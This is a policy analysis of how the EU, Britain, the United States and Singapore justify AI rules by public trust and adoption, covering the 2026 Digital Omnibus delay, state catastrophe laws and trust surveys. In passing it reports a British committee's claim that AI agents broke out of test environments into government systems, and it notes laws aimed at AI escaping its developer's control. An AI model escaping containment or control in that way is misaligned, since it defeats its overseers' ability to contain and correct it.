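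Developers can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that the Code covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies that sign this chapter agree to set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and not to release a model that fails to meet them. Laux and colleagues' objection applies more strongly here, because a large disaster would harm people who never use the model. The Joint Research Centre also found that tests for these risks were still at an early stage, so even a careful and honest company may be unable to tell whether its model meets the criteria it set.

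The contrast does not prove that the adoption argument weakened the high-risk rules, or that leaving it out made the rules for advanced models stricter. Lawmakers would probably have written different duties for advanced models whatever reasons they gave, because they could not list every use of a model that can do thousands of jobs and had no settled technical standards to require.

The chapter still applies only to models that a company places, or plans to place, on the EU market. A company that plans to sell a model may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training, but a model used only for the company's own research and development falls outside the definition. A company could therefore build a model with every capability that worried lawmakers in Recital 110 and have no duties to the Commission under this chapter until it prepared to put the model on the market.

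## The 2026 delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules

Companies that sell AI for hiring, credit and other high-risk uses were due to meet the AI Act's requirements on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier gave them until December 2027. Lawmakers had adopted the requirements partly to promote the uptake of AI, but supporters of a delay argued that starting on time would hold AI back in Europe.

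The amendment is called the Digital Omnibus on AI, after the EU's term for a law that changes several others at once. It is the closest thing to a test of whether lawmakers back down from a rule justified as a way to increase adoption once people say it slows adoption. The test is imperfect because the requirements had not yet applied to anyone and neither side could show how they affected trust or use.

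### From proposal to law

In July 2025, before the Commission proposed the delay, 43 associations wrote to three European commissioners to oppose any "stop the clock" mechanism, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups and BEUC is the European consumers' organisation. When the Commission asked for evidence that autumn, several business groups wanted a delay, while campaigners and citizens saw no need for one. Small companies mostly asked for guidance and support rather than changes to the law, as the parliamentary researcher Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

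On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards and other tools that help companies comply. The rules would apply to the uses listed in the Act six months after the Commission confirmed that these tools were ready, and to AI inside regulated products 12 months after. The latest start dates would be December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

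National governments and Parliament preferred fixed dates and chose the latest ones the Commission had allowed. This gave companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready. Negotiators hoped to finish in late April 2026 but disagreed over AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks.

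In March, the European Parliament backed its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the final vote on 16 June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Governments approved the law on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists the main date changes.

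| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems with a listed use, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National schemes for testing AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

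### What lawmakers postponed, loosened and tightened

The postponement will be permanent for some products. Under the 2024 Act, a high-risk system already on sale when the rules start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Lawmakers moved this cut-off to the new dates. In recital 39 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they explained that one early sale protects every later copy of the same type and model. A company that first sells a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 could therefore still sell that version in 2035 without meeting the requirements. Most software changes too often for one version to be sold that long, but the company first judges whether a change is significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, as the 2024 Act already required.

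Lawmakers also loosened several rules outright:

- **Machinery.** Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machines such as industrial robots. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028, so the effect on safety depends on what it writes.
- **Safety parts.** AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.
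- **Staff training.** Companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level.
- **Medium-sized companies.** Firms with up to about 750 employees can use simplified paperwork that the Act had reserved for smaller ones.

The Commission had proposed that companies no longer have to publicly register systems they declared exempt from the high-risk rules. In January, the EU's data-protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected that this would tempt companies to claim exemptions they did not deserve (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Lawmakers kept the registration requirement but shortened the entries. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine organisations, companies no longer have to publish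 their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system.

The main tightening was a ban that the Commission had not proposed. From 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) calls the ban an overdue response to the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people had used to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children. The ban also covers general-purpose tools that can readily produce such images and lack adequate safeguards, and products already on sale are not exempt.

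Lawmakers justified the ban mainly by the harm the images cause, describing them as sexual violence and abuse. They added that it would make companies' obligations clearer, but did not suggest that it would make people trust AI or use it more. They did not wait for technical standards before requiring "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. They gave a few examples, such as filters and training models to refuse, and allowed companies about four months to comply. The same approach would have been harder for the high-risk rules, which cover far more products and duties, but lawmakers sometimes act without standards when they think a harm is plain.

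The rules for general-purpose AI models stayed on schedule, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers had justified the duties for the most advanced models by the danger, rather than by trust or adoption. This difference in justification might seem to explain why they postponed only the rules they had defended as a way to increase adoption, but the availability of guidance could explain it equally well. Developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow, and the rules had been in force for a year.

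### The reasons officials gave

In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI (2025), the Commission gave practical reasons for the delay. Standards and its own guidance were late, and some governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the Act or the bodies that would check products. The Commission warned that applying the rules before these were in place could sharply raise costs and slow innovation. Lawmakers repeated these reasons in recital 40, except the one about innovation, and concluded that the extra cost was too high to justify keeping the 2026 date.

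Neither the Commission nor the lawmakers gave trust as a reason for the delay. The final law's recitals contain the word "trustworthy" only once, where lawmakers repeat the Act's aim of promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI. In 2020 the Commission had called lack of trust "a main factor" holding back uptake. If it still believed that, it should have counted slower uptake among the drawbacks of postponing the rules.

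The Commission instead estimated how much businesses would save. Niestadt reports a figure of up to €429.5 million a year, including €68 million to €204 million from the new dates. More than half of the total came from ending the staff-training duty, which lawmakers eventually weakened but did not end. The Commission carried out no impact assessment, saying the changes were "technical in nature", so it had no comparable estimate of the harm or mistrust that a delay might cause.

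Critics and outside researchers were more likely to mention trust. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, welcomed simplification when it "clarifies obligations, empowers individuals, and strengthens trust". Niestadt also cites research by Väyrynen and colleagues, who argue that the Act could increase public trust and give companies the clarity to innovate with more confidence. Supporters of the delay cited adoption, which had also been a reason to write the rules, but did not mention trust. One of them, quoted in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, said that a competitive Europe must "make it easier to use AI".

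### Objections and replies

EDRi and its partners objected that people would face AI in workplaces, schools and policing for longer without the promised protection. They also thought the new dates would encourage companies to rush products onto the market before the cut-off. This is their strongest point about safety, because the exemption for existing products rewards an early launch. Other laws still give some protection. An employer whose software unfairly rejects women still breaks EU discrimination law, but a rejected applicant will find this harder to prove if the software company has kept no logs.

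The paper's other main complaint was that if companies can have one law reopened before it applies, they have little reason to prepare for the next. The organisations also feared that a popular ban on abusive images would make a weaker law look protective. They thought the ban was worded so broadly that it might cover lawful adult content.

The data-protection bodies were less hostile. In their full opinion, which Romania's data-protection authority, ANSPDCP, also published, they accepted that some of the reasons for delay might be "at least partially objective". They asked lawmakers to keep the original date for some duties, such as transparency. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue Joint Opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they also questioned whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty. Lawmakers addressed that last concern by setting fixed dates, but chose the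 latest ones the proposal allowed.

Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led the work in Parliament, said the aim was "establishing legal certainty by extending certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture", according to The Sofia Globe's *European Parliament approves AI Act amendments, ‘nudifier’ ban*. The other, Arba Kokalari, described the amending law as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" (The Brussels Times, *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools*, 2026). Supporters can fairly say that the high-risk list, the duties and the fines mostly survived. EDRi replies that companies have to prepare for the rules anyway, and that prompt guidance and well-staffed authorities would have given them certainty without a delay.

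### Which explanation fits best

Missing standards explain the postponement well. Without them, a company has to guess what a general phrase such as "appropriate" accuracy requires. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, also found the longer timetable reasonable. But the Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications when standards are late, and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Officials had therefore caused some of the problem they cited, as with MAFF's uncounted cattle. Late standards also do not explain why lawmakers weakened the training duty or shortened the register entries.

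The EU's drive for competitiveness explains those changes better. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported to the Commission that heavy regulation was holding European companies back. The Commission then set out to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent for all businesses and 35 per cent for smaller ones by 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, counts ten omnibus packages, on subjects including chemicals, the environment, defence and food safety. Officials with such a target look for savings in every law, whatever reasons lawmakers gave for passing it.

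Pressure from industry best explains the exception for machinery. EDRi blames intense lobbying by companies and by the German government, and Germany has a large machinery industry. Standards for medical devices were also late, but those devices stayed under the Act. The evidence that industry obtained the delay itself is weaker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, asked for the exact dates that lawmakers adopted, but these were already the Commission's latest dates. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported critics' view that Europe was "caving in to Big Tech".

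The US government had also put pressure on Europe. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. This pressure may have made the Commission more willing to act. But the rules for general-purpose models, which mainly affect American developers, stayed on schedule, and the clearest exception went to an industry in which Germany is strong. If the US government did influence the result, it got surprisingly little of what mattered most to the largest American AI companies.

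The adoption argument probably mattered less than any of these. Lawmakers never said that the Act had failed to create trust or that trust no longer mattered. But the argument did make the delay easier to defend, because a government that promises more use of AI can keep that aim while changing its mind about which rules serve it. The delay was harder to reconcile with the rules' other purpose, protecting people's rights, so the Commission had to insist that it would not lower protection.

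### Other EU rules that started late

If the adoption argument made the high-risk rules vulnerable, EU rules defended only as a way to prevent harm should have been postponed less often. Some of these have been postponed too. The EU tightened its medical devices law in 2017, after a French company had sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. In 2020, lawmakers delayed the start by a year because of the pandemic. In 2023, they gave makers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, because there were too few approved bodies to check the devices and hospitals risked shortages.

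The EU's 2023 law against deforestation bans the sale of cocoa, coffee, beef and other goods produced on recently cleared land. Its supporters did not defend it as a way to increase sales of these goods. It was due to apply to larger companies from December 2024, but lawmakers postponed it by a year, and then by another year because the computer system for companies' declarations was not ready. In April 2025 they also postponed new duties on large companies to report on sustainability and to check their suppliers for abuses.

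EU lawmakers therefore also postpone rules that have nothing to do with adoption, often because the people or systems needed to run them are not ready. A few examples cannot show whether they postpone these rules less readily than rules they promised would increase trust or use. To find out, a researcher would need to sort a larger sample of EU safety laws by whether lawmakers had made that promise, then compare laws that were equally ready to start. The Commission's internal papers would also help. Much of what is known about MAFF's motives, for example, comes from minutes that an inquiry later made public.

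If the standards are ready by the next deadline, December 2027, and lawmakers postpone the rules again, the official reason for the 2026 delay will look much weaker. Preparations are already slipping. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission would not set up the register of high-risk systems until the second half of 2027.

A survey could test the argument about adoption by tracking how many companies buy job-ranking software, which is high-risk, and marketing software, which mostly is not, before and after the rules start in December 2027. Purchases of job-ranking software should then grow more slowly than purchases of marketing software if the rules hold back use, and faster if the Commission was right in 2020 that regulation increases adoption. Employers buy the job-ranking software, though, so the survey would show little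 about whether job applicants trust it.

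## Britain, the United States and Singapore draw different rules from the same aim

The British government, like the EU, wants people to trust AI and use it widely, but Britain has never passed a general AI law. In the United States, President Trump gave federal agencies the same aim in 2019, a year before the European Commission's White Paper, and his officials then warned agencies against strict rules. Singapore relied on voluntary tests until 2026, when the minister responsible for AI began to argue for rules closer to those that govern airlines.

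### Britain's postponed AI bill

In the 2023 White Paper, ministers set out five principles on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to later require regulators to take account of them, but lost office in 2024 without doing so.

Parliament's committees did not object at first. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee complained that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and wanted more attention to AI's opportunities, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). In May a Commons committee judged the regulator-by-regulator approach right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

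The Labour Party won that year's election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In January 2025, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to spread AI through the economy and public services. He said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". Matt Clifford, the investor who wrote the plan, recommended that regulators publish annual reports on how they had enabled growth through AI. He also wanted the government to foster public trust, but Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reports that two research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, noted that the plan made no specific commitments on this. In December 2025, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill".

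### The polls and the government's answer

The Ada Lovelace Institute published a poll on AI regulation the day after Kendall in effect dismissed the bill (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*). *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), by an associate director of the institute, compared the answers of the 1,928 adults polled with government policy. Of those adults, 89 per cent agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Only 38 per cent thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules, and 84 per cent were concerned that the government would put the technology industry's needs before the public's.

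The institute used these results to argue that stricter rules would help AI adoption. In CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, its UK policy lead, Nuala Polo, said the government was betting heavily on AI but that "success requires public trust". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI* (2025) reported an earlier survey of 3,513 people, in which 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years before.

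These polls measure what people want better than they predict what people will do. In a separate survey in 2025, more than half of British adults said they had used generative AI, such as chatbots, in the past year. If both results are right, at least four in ten adults have used AI tools and think companies should prove such products safe before release. Some may believe the products have already been proven safe. The rest are like the people in O'Neill's example who tell pollsters they distrust food companies but still eat their food.

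Parker's evidence about organisations is more persuasive. Most family doctors in one study saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI, and many police forces had hesitated to use newer biometric tools without a clear legal framework. But a doctor who fears being sued over an AI's mistake may want legal certainty more than reassurance about the AI.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 that Britain would capture the benefits of AI "only if people adopt it with trust" (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). But he did not accept that this required approval before release. He said existing privacy and equality laws already covered AI, and most regulators checked compliance afterwards. When Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which need prior approval, he replied that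 it was much more like the internet. She later reminded him that three regulators had told the committee that none of them could forbid a new AI product.

Narayan's approach was to look for harms and close the gaps in the law that allowed them. His main example was chatbots that fell outside the Online Safety Act, for which ministers were seeking new powers. MPs had requested a review of gaps across all uses of AI in 2023, but when asked about one, Narayan said he had not seen it. His approach can deal with harms that victims report, but it offers little protection when nobody yet knows whether a harm exists.

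### Voluntary checks

To build trust, the British government turned to assurance, in which specialists test an AI system and vouch for it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out a plan to develop the industry. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium on assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) describes the consortium's aims as building trust in AI and helping the economy grow "through responsible AI adoption".

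No general law requires companies to buy these checks. That might not matter if customers noticed which products lacked them, because a company with a good product would pay for a check and buyers would grow suspicious of the others. If customers do not notice, as with much of the software that employers and public bodies use on people, the company with the worst product can decline to buy one.

That July, ministers told the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) inquiry that most of their effort in AI was still going into spreading its use. Blair McDougall, the minister for small business, thought business use of AI was widespread but shallow, partly because of "a trust issue".

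### Lawmakers' calls for legislation in 2026

Parliament then became much more demanding. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, based on rights to equality, privacy and a remedy for harm. The committee thought its proposals were compatible with growth, but did not justify them as a way to increase the use of AI. The same month, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

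In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, used the adoption argument to call for much stricter rules. It wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain must spread AI through its economy and society, but that "this will not happen if AI is not trusted." It cited AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, that had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. It found ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to inspect models or stop their release, and of any duty to report incidents or provide evidence of safety before release.

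In 2023, ministers used the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. The main change since then was in the evidence of danger. The committee's summary describes incidents but no measured fall in trust or use, so the danger supports its case for legislation better than adoption does.

Ministers' language changed too. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan called the safety of the public a "non-negotiable priority" and promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but not to rely on law alone. On 30 November Burnham published a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. He read MPs a passage in which the institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham called for an international agreement on four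 guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public confidence that AI is "a force for good, not harm" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

Even so, the government did not propose a law. It wants to reach an international agreement first, through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the BBC a further reason, saying that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 7 December 2026).

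Reynolds's objection concerns the supply of AI. British customers might trust the best models and still be unable to use them if American developers withheld them. The risk is plausible because Britain would be a small market to lose. But avoiding regulation has not guaranteed access. In July, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models, although Britain had no AI law. The AI Security Institute also depends on companies' goodwill to test models before release, because it cannot force them to cooperate, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

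### American federal policy since 2019

In February 2019 President Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI, which told agencies to foster public trust so that the country could realise the technology's full potential. In November 2020 the White House budget office issued guidance for agencies that regulate private companies' AI. The first of its ten principles was public trust, which the office expected the adoption of AI to depend on.

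The European Commission had used the same reasoning nine months earlier to propose binding rules for high-risk AI. The budget office told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard, and to consider whether they needed to regulate at all. A second order, in December 2020, repeated that adoption depended on trust and set principles for the government's own AI, including that it be safe, accurate and understandable.

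Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which had led the government to ask developers of the largest models for their safety test results. But federal agencies still have to follow rules when they use AI. The April 2025 memorandum, whose title names both innovation and public trust, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects, train staff, monitor results and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the systems, although a senior official in each agency can grant waivers.

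The federal government therefore regulated its own use of AI more strictly than most private companies' use. The difference is reasonable because a person who applies for a benefit cannot choose a rival agency. But it leaves the companies that build the models with no general federal duty to prove them safe.

In its discussion of private companies, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described slow adoption, especially by large organisations, as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of AI tools. It blamed distrust or poor understanding of AI, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It proposed a "try-first" culture, places where companies could test AI under relaxed rules, and work on standards and evaluation.

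### The view that confidence comes from use

On this view, people learn to trust AI by using it, so rules that delay its use delay the experience that would reassure them. Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot for a month learns where it helps and where it makes things up, and can judge it better than a shopper who relies on a certificate. Governments should therefore remove obstacles, let people try useful products, and correct the faults that appear.

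The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, has gathered evidence for the first part of this argument. It surveyed 3,727 British adults with the polling company Ipsos in 2025. Gilbert and Zandermann's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) reports that 26 per cent of weekly AI users saw the technology as a risk to society, compared with 56 per cent of non-users. After the institute adjusted for demographic differences, weekly users were still more likely than average to see AI as an opportunity.

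The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether using AI made them more confident or confident people used AI more. Gilbert and Zandermann think both happen, and call it a "self-reinforcing spiral". They support rapid adoption and Britain's sector-by-sector approach, but want the government to close gaps in the law and address the dangers of the most advanced models.

Experience is a good guide to faults that users can see, but a poor guide to delayed harms, as BSE showed. People who have watched a tool succeed and fail have their own evidence about it, so their trust can meet O'Neill's test of being well placed. Gilbert and Zandermann also distinguish people who choose an AI tool from people on whom others use one, such as job applicants, who learn almost nothing about the software from being rejected.

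### Two state laws about catastrophe

California and New York have gone further than the federal government, and their legislators gave a different main reason. Both states' laws target the largest developers of the most advanced models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duty of large developers | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | The same |
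| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an AI contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. California's legislators cited hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns, and mentioned public trust as one of several benefits of openness. The governor, Gavin Newsom, gave public trust more prominence when he signed the law, saying that the law "builds public trust as this emerging technology rapidly evolves".

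New York's legislators put even more emphasis on preventing catastrophe. The bill they passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. She defended the result as a safety standard that would hold the biggest developers to account while the federal government lagged behind.

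Both laws are justified mainly by the risk of catastrophic harm, but neither requires a developer to obtain approval or meet a fixed level of safety. In 2024, California's legislators passed a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care, be able to shut a model down, and pay for outside audits. Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that because it covered only the largest models, it could give the public "a false sense of security" about the technology. A year later he praised a lighter law on the grounds of public trust.

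The federal government has opposed much of this state activity. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hold the industry back. A year later California's law was in force and New York's was weeks from taking effect. Trump's language had also changed. When Burnham spoke of "guardrails" in November 2026, he credited the word to Trump.

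### Singapore and the comparison with aviation

Singapore began with a voluntary framework for managing AI, published in 2019. In 2022 it introduced AI Verify, a set of software tests and questions that companies can use to check their own systems against agreed principles, such as fairness and transparency. An official at its media and technology regulator said in 2023 that Singapore was not looking at regulating AI. But Parliament did pass laws on particular harms, including a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates.

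On 17 September 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, compared AI to civil aviation, as reported in AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). Air travellers expect to arrive safely, she wrote, because of enormous effort by manufacturers, maintenance crews and airports, and "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations". She argued that civil aviation would never have grown without those assurances, and added, "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI."

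The history of early American aviation partly supports her argument. Industry leaders urged Congress to regulate because they believed flying could not reach its commercial potential while the public thought it dangerous. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the government began to license pilots and certify aircraft. Airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and more than 170,000 in 1929. But Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in 1927, the government was paying airlines to carry mail, and manufacturers were building larger and better aircraft, so the law does not account for all the growth.

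Airlines also have a commercial reason to be safe that AI companies often lack. A crash is public and sudden, investigators can usually establish its cause, and passengers are among the victims, so careless airlines lose customers. A company whose AI gives bad advice to a few people, or helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers, may lose none. For such harms, the aviation comparison supports strict rules as a way to protect people, but it is weaker evidence that they would raise demand.

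Teo said safeguards for AI were still taking shape and would need more research, and that Singapore would build them alongside adoption through testing, guidance and its AI Safety Institute. She proposed no particular law, whereas following the aviation model closely would mean requiring approval before use, as aviation authorities do for new aircraft. In April 2026 Singapore also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. Ng Cher Pong, who runs the technology regulator, called standards "a launchpad for rapid adoption and scaling".

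### How much the aim of adoption decides

Narayan and Teo both wanted people to adopt AI with confidence. Narayan compared AI with the internet, which spread without anyone approving each website, while Teo compared it with flying. Each comparison reflected a judgement about how dangerous AI is and how easily people can undo its mistakes, which pointed to the rules each had in mind.

The American plan also shows that the aim of increasing adoption does not settle which remedy to use, because the plan's three explanations for slow adoption call for different ones. If people do not understand AI, they may need a chance to try it. If regulation is too complicated, the government should simplify it, and if nobody has set clear standards, the government should help to write some. An official has to know which problem matters most before choosing among these remedies.

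The aim of building trust to increase adoption counts against some policies, such as an expensive rule that reassures nobody, as Europe's labels on GM food may have been, or leaving a frightening fault uncorrected once customers know about it. It gives little guidance on policies between those extremes, particularly on the loss of control that worried Burnham most. If strict controls delayed the best models' arrival in Britain, a minister would have to decide whether the extra safety justified the lost use, and could not settle that by counting users.

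The business committee identified ten gaps and put the lack of a definition of acceptable risk first. It wanted the government to define acceptable risk and answer to Parliament for that definition, whereas the EU's high-risk rules usually leave companies to decide what risk is acceptable.

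## Surveys and experiments on rules, trust and the use of AI

The British, American and Singaporean governments disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI, but each counted on trust to spread its use. Researchers have studied whether rules raise trust, and whether trust raises use, mostly by asking people questions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, and only 12.4 per cent used survey experiments, which are much better at showing cause and effect.

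As with GM food, a survey that finds that people who trust AI more also use it more cannot show which caused the other. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups and tell each group something different, such as that a product has or lacks official approval. Because the groups are alike on average, a clear difference in their answers comes from what they were told. But the questions are usually about invented products, and people who say they would use one may not do so. Researchers have rarely been able to study a real AI rule that affected some people and not others, as Vermont's GM labels did.

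### What people say would help

*Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) reported PAICE, a survey of 4,006 people in eight EU countries. It was conducted in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Of six measures for increasing trust in AI, national laws guaranteeing ethical standards were the most popular, and 76 per cent of people called them important or very important. The least popular measure, using diverse design teams and consulting a range of interested groups, still won 64 per cent. Because a majority rated each measure important, the answers do not show which one would change people's behaviour.

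The same people had little confidence in those who would write the laws. National governments ranked above only social media companies among six bodies that might ensure a beneficial use of AI. Universities and research centres ranked first, with 67 per cent. About 30 per cent had heard of the proposed AI Act, which was still new.

More people agreed that education would improve trust in AI (71 per cent) than said they would take a free course on it (61 per cent). Among people who thought they knew little about AI, only half said they would. Saying yes did not commit anyone to attending.

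Later surveys found the same demand for rules. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and 83 per cent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with safeguards such as monitoring, human oversight or independent checks. In *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (2026), Lagonsin reported that 70 per cent of more than 2,300 Australians said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place.

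The Australian question is close to the adoption argument, but people answering it had to predict their own behaviour under rules that do not exist. Each person can imagine the rules they would like best, such as a ban on deepfakes or a guarantee that no employer will replace them with software, and no real law will satisfy everyone who said yes. The question is also leading, because it pairs a worry with a remedy. Some people may want strict rules because they would prefer less AI in their lives, like those who wanted independent regulators to keep GM food out.

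In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with the features of each proposal set at random. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps between government and company control, or between international and national rules. The preference for safety held in six of the countries, but in China it was too small to rule out chance. The researchers did not ask whether people would trust or use AI more under the rules they chose.

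Surveys also disagree about who supports regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used a representative American survey from 2023, found that people who trusted the government tended to support regulation of AI, while people who trusted AI companies tended to support it less. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulation and either kind of trust. If the American result is right, people who trust AI companies, presumably their most willing customers, see less need for the rules meant to increase adoption.

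### Experiments with approval and labels

Two American experiments tested what happens when patients learn that a regulator has approved a medical AI. For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked 3,000 adults to imagine visiting a clinic with a rash, where an AI would make a first diagnosis from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied six features, including approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. They also varied how well the AI performed compared with doctors and whether a clinician was present.

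Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, used a similar method with 340 patients. The patients compared 16 pairs of information labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat, and said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested a label for "trustworthy AI" in three experiments. The largest had 846 British adults, whom a polling platform selected to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Some read about an AI with a label that listed the seven requirements from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and learned that experts had checked it. Others read about the same AI and learned that it had no label. For half the participants the AI judged applications for jobs or university places,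 and for the other half it recommended music or television series.

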